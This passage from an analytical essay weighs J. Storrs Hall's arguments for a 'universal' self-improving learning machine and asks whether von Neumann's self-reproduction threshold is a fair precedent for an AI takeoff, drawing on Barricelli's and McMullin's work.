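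Yampolskiy puts von Neumann's sentence about an "explosive" process beside the best-known passages from Good and Minsky. He presents all three as echoes of Turing's child machine and dates them to 1966. Burks's edition of von Neumann's lecture did appear that year, but von Neumann gave the lecture in December 1949, before Turing published his proposal.

The quotation supports very little of what follows it. Yampolskiy says that nobody knows how intelligent or how large a program has to be to start improving itself. He also says that whether any system can intentionally invent one more capable than itself is a fundamental open problem. Von Neumann's design would settle that question only if building from a description counted as inventing.

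### Hall's universal learner

In his argument, Hall calls a learning machine universal if it can improve itself without limit. This is a much stronger condition than the universality of a computer, which can run any program but need not improve one.

Hall separates universality from the similar abilities to build an equal and to work faster. If people built an AI as intelligent as themselves, and it built another, the series could continue forever at the same level of intelligence. He assumed that computers would get about 1,000 times faster in ten years at the same cost. A human-level AI could then produce a person's lifetime of intellectual work in a couple of weeks, but it might still be unable to learn anything that a person could not.

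He gives three arguments against universality:

- **Animals.** Chimpanzees learn, but they would never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they worked on it. People also learn in phases, such as the one for language, and then settle into a stable understanding of the world. No known mind improves itself without limit, so anyone who thinks it possible has to show how.
- **Past failures.** The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, one of the founding events of AI, listed self-improvement among seven topics to study. In the following decades, programs that learned from experience could not learn outside a fixed area, and more general programs "learned" only when people programmed them. This is the record behind the "bootstrap fallacy".
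- **Inductive bias.** Any useful learning program has to trade generality for speed, so none can be universal.

Hall replies to the bootstrap fallacy that the failures all come from below the threshold, and the same reply applies to the argument from animals. The argument from inductive bias is about learning machines in general. Hall replies that a group can contain many different biases even if each member has only one.

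Hall's arguments in favour vary in strength. One uses a prediction method devised by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, which would find any regularity in a sequence of symbols. No computer can carry it out exactly, but Hall sees no barrier to ever better approximations. He does not account for the computing power they need, which could rise so steeply that the next improvement becomes impractical.

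Hall also argues that many people feel no limit to what they could learn with enough time. Nobody can picture a four-dimensional object, yet people learn to work with such objects and find it easier with practice. Hall accepts that people might fail to notice their limits, and that many get stuck at mathematics or music.

Hall also points to how different humans are from their nearest relatives. Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than ours, but by his account their technology hardly changed for 100,000 years. He admits that his source on Neanderthals was out of date. Like Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees, this is evidence of a capability threshold for technology, but it doesn't show that humans can improve themselves without limit.

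Hall's argument from evolution is more useful. Evolution kept producing more complex organisms, even though greater complexity means more ways to change an organism. Hall infers that something keeps the search manageable, since otherwise evolution should have stalled at single-celled life, much as Lenat's program AM stalled in elementary mathematics. Part of the explanation may be that small genetic changes often produce interesting changes in an animal. Lenat had found that the same was true of small changes to short Lisp programs, but not to longer ones.

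### The "concept constructor"

Hall draws an explicit analogy with von Neumann's work on self-reproduction. No manufacturing system that people have built can reproduce itself, but living cells can, so this record doesn't prove that self-reproduction is impossible. In von Neumann's design, a universal constructor makes it possible. Hall suggests that a "concept constructor" in the mind might do the same for learning, so that a mind made of software could keep adding software to itself. He compares such a mind to a young reptile that will keep growing all its life. The reptile eats in nibbles when small and in gulps when large, but given time, the small animal could have eaten all the same food.

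The first half of the analogy is sound. A long record of failure doesn't prove that something is impossible, and self-reproduction is a good example.

The second half has a serious gap. Von Neumann's constructor turns a description into a machine, so a concept constructor would turn a description of a concept into a working concept. It could then understand any idea that somebody explained well enough, but a researcher has to find ideas that nobody has explained yet. AM already had a concept constructor in this sense, because Lisp could run any definition that AM wrote, but AM still ran out of good definitions.

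### From the scientific community to a single machine

Hall finds the argument from the scientific community the most compelling. The community isn't restricted by a single scientist's limited memory and lifespan, and Hall sees no upper bound on what it can learn in the long run. He argues that if people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that emulates the whole community, so human-level intelligence would be enough for universality.

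This replaces unlimited self-improvement with unlimited learning. Physics has advanced enormously while physicists' brains have stayed the same. Scientists have also improved their methods, for example by using statistics and computers, but the growth of knowledge doesn't show how much better they have become at research.

Hall adds that science and technology have improved themselves along an exponential trend. But recruitment alone could produce such a trend. If research output and the number of scientists both double every 15 years, output grows exponentially while each scientist achieves no more than before. To show that science improves itself, one would have to separate growth in output per scientist from growth in the number of scientists.

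Copies of one machine may also lack the variety that makes a community effective. In Hall's account, individuals often have the wrong bias for a problem, but among many people somebody is likely to have the right one. His example is Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift against the orthodoxy of his field. If each scientist has a 1% chance of having the right bias, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent scientists has it is 63%, but for a hundred identical copies of one scientist it is still 1%. An AI company would have to create useful variety on purpose, which it could try to do by training its copies differently or giving them different instructions.

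Hall suspects that the average person is just below universality and that research scientists, whose IQs he puts at about 140, are closer to it. He wonders whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would merely get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would take off. He concedes that IQ tests do not measure the ability to innovate. He concludes that AI must reach the level of research scientists, and there must be a community of them, before unlimited feedback can start. Any takeoff would therefore be slower than people had imagined.

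The need for a community is a weaker constraint than this suggests. If hardware improves at the rate he gives, a computer that could run one AI scientist would have a successor ten years later that could run a thousand at the same cost. Buying more computers would shorten the wait. He also points out that people take years to grow up and about another decade to become experts, but only the first AI scientist would need such training, because the others could be copies. The need for a community might therefore delay the start of a takeoff by up to a decade without slowing it afterwards.

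Another reason Hall expected a slow start was that programs that write programs were among the least developed parts of AI in 2007. He therefore predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". That reason largely no longer applies, since language models were already writing useful code by 2021. His emphasis on a community has held up better. In 2026, many people and AI agents share the work of improving AI at the leading laboratories, which looks more like a research community than a lone seed AI.

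### Comparing the two thresholds

The table compares von Neumann's threshold with the one that a self-sustaining AI takeoff would have to cross.

| | Von Neumann's machine | AI takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| What has to pass the threshold | Complication, or in practice the ability to build from descriptions | The gain that each improvement brings to later ones |
| Source of improvements | A designer or random changes | Increasingly, the AI itself |
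| How good changes are selected | The design includes no method | Tests, or the AI's own judgement |
| Below the threshold | Machines can build only simpler machines | Progress slows or stops |
| Above the threshold | Complication can be maintained or grow, at any speed | Progress speeds up until something limits it |

Von Neumann's threshold is less clearly located than the gain threshold. He guessed that a machine would need millions of parts. McCulloch reported a private estimate that specifying such a machine would take about as much information as a full-sized protein molecule can carry. A chain of 500 amino acids, drawn from 20 kinds, can carry only about 2,200 bits. Parts and bits are different units, but the estimates show how little anyone could say about the size required.

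The threshold isn't sharp either if it is defined as the point where a machine gains a universal constructor. McMullin (1992), in *Artificial Knowledge*, argues that something less than a universal constructor could also support open-ended growth in complexity. A constructor that can build nearly every kind of machine would do just as well, while one that can build only itself, like Langton's loop, would be no use, and no exact point between them marks where a constructor can build enough. A chain of improvements does have an exact threshold, even if it is hard to measure, which is that each improvement leads to one more of equal worth.

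Von Neumann's machine also depends on an outside source for its improvements. McMullin notes that natural selection can increase complexity only along paths where fitness rises. If a better machine needs two changes that are each harmful alone, selection will tend to remove the first before the second arrives. An engineer can make both changes together, and so could an AI that understood the problem. The comparison with von Neumann's machine therefore understates what an AI could do in this respect.

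Experiments by Nils Aall Barricelli in the 1950s show how little reproduction and mutation can achieve by themselves. In his first simulations, which he drew on graph paper, numbers copied themselves along a row of squares, and collisions between them produced mutations (Taylor and Dorin, *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, 2020). Barricelli found that the numbers never became anything more complex than numbers, however many mutations occurred.

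Barricelli then changed the rules so that a number could copy itself only with another number's help. On a computer at Princeton, numbers formed groups that reproduced together, and some groups could repair damage. In later experiments, he had groups play a simple game to decide which could occupy a contested square. Their play improved in several runs but not consistently, and in at least one run a parasite disrupted the progress. These numbers had no universal constructor, so he did not test von Neumann's design. But each advance came after he had changed the rules, and heritable variation alone did not steer the numbers toward improvement.

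The analogy is even weaker below the threshold, where von Neumann expected machines to produce ever simpler offspring. A program that can't improve itself doesn't usually degenerate, because a computer can copy it exactly. AM stopped making good discoveries, but it kept the ones it had made. Language models can degenerate through model collapse, but this happens because rare examples are lost, not because the models are too simple to hold a description.

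Von Neumann's design implies no particular speed of reproduction above the threshold. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proposed "artificial living plants", machines that would build copies of themselves from air, water and soil. According to Taylor and Dorin, Moore thought the machines would have to double in number faster than money at compound interest for the scheme to make economic sense. At 5% a year, money doubles in about 14 years, so a machine that took 20 years to copy itself would be a poor investment even if it reproduced without any loss of complication.

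McMullin also argues that if a constructor can build a universal computer and connect it to sensors and moving parts, its offspring can in principle show any pattern of behaviour in a very large class, provided they may run as slowly as necessary. He calls it a "very moot point" whether this allowance concedes too much. In an argument about takeoff it does, because a machine that needs a century to design its successor would not outpace humans.

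### What carries over

Von Neumann's design refutes the principle that a machine can make only machines simpler than itself, at least if "simpler" means having fewer working parts. The principle covers all machines, so one counterexample is enough to refute it.

People still use versions of the principle to argue against the possibility of self-improving AI. Yampolskiy lists the suggestion that a system can't produce more intelligence for the same reason that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. But complication isn't conserved the way energy is, since von Neumann's machine takes parts from its surroundings and arranges them into something more complicated than itself. Anyone who thinks intelligence is conserved when one machine builds another needs a separate argument for that.

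Von Neumann's design shows that a machine can build offspring more complicated than itself, but a takeoff needs much more. Nothing in the design makes an added component useful or guides the next change toward an improvement. The constructor also doesn't get better at building, because it builds the thousandth new component in exactly the same way as the first.

Von Neumann's way of describing machines also holds a smaller lesson for AI. McMullin observes that many descriptions in von Neumann's code still describe some machine after a small change, which makes it much more practical to search by small changes. But the quality of a notation can vary gradually, so this advantage doesn't create a threshold.

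### Ordinary computers are already above it

The best case for treating von Neumann's threshold as a precedent is that once a machine can follow any description in a very broad class, a better design requires only a new description and no change to the machine. A loom, by contrast, can weave any number of cloths but will never produce a better loom. Turing's universal machine can match even a machine twice its size and complexity by following a description of it. In the Hixon lecture, von Neumann called this no more mysterious than following a dictionary and a grammar.

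Von Neumann extended this idea to physical machines, but software doesn't need the extension, since the marks on a tape can themselves be a program. A computer that runs a weak AI could run a far better one without being rebuilt, if it has enough memory and speed, while a pocket calculator could run neither. So a modest difference in design can make an enormous class of programs possible all at once, which is a real example of the kind of threshold that critical-mass arguments propose.

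The strongest objection to treating von Neumann's threshold as a precedent is that every ordinary programmable computer is above it, yet most programs never improve themselves. A word processor and the Darwin Gödel Machine can run on the same computer, so the threshold can't explain why only the second edits its own code, or why its improvement eventually levels off.

A defender could reply that the threshold applies to the program rather than the computer. A word processor doesn't write other programs, even though its computer could run them. But the ability to express any program isn't enough to keep improvement going, since coding agents that write Python have it and have still reached plateaus. A system can also improve a great deal without this ability. AlphaGo Zero could only adjust the numbers in a neural network of fixed design, yet it became far better at Go than any person.

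Hall's definition avoids the objection because an ordinary computer can't improve itself without limit, so it isn't universal in his sense. But von Neumann's constructor isn't universal in that sense either, since it never improves its own descriptions. The constructor is a precedent for machines that build more complicated machines, but only a metaphor for an AI takeoff.
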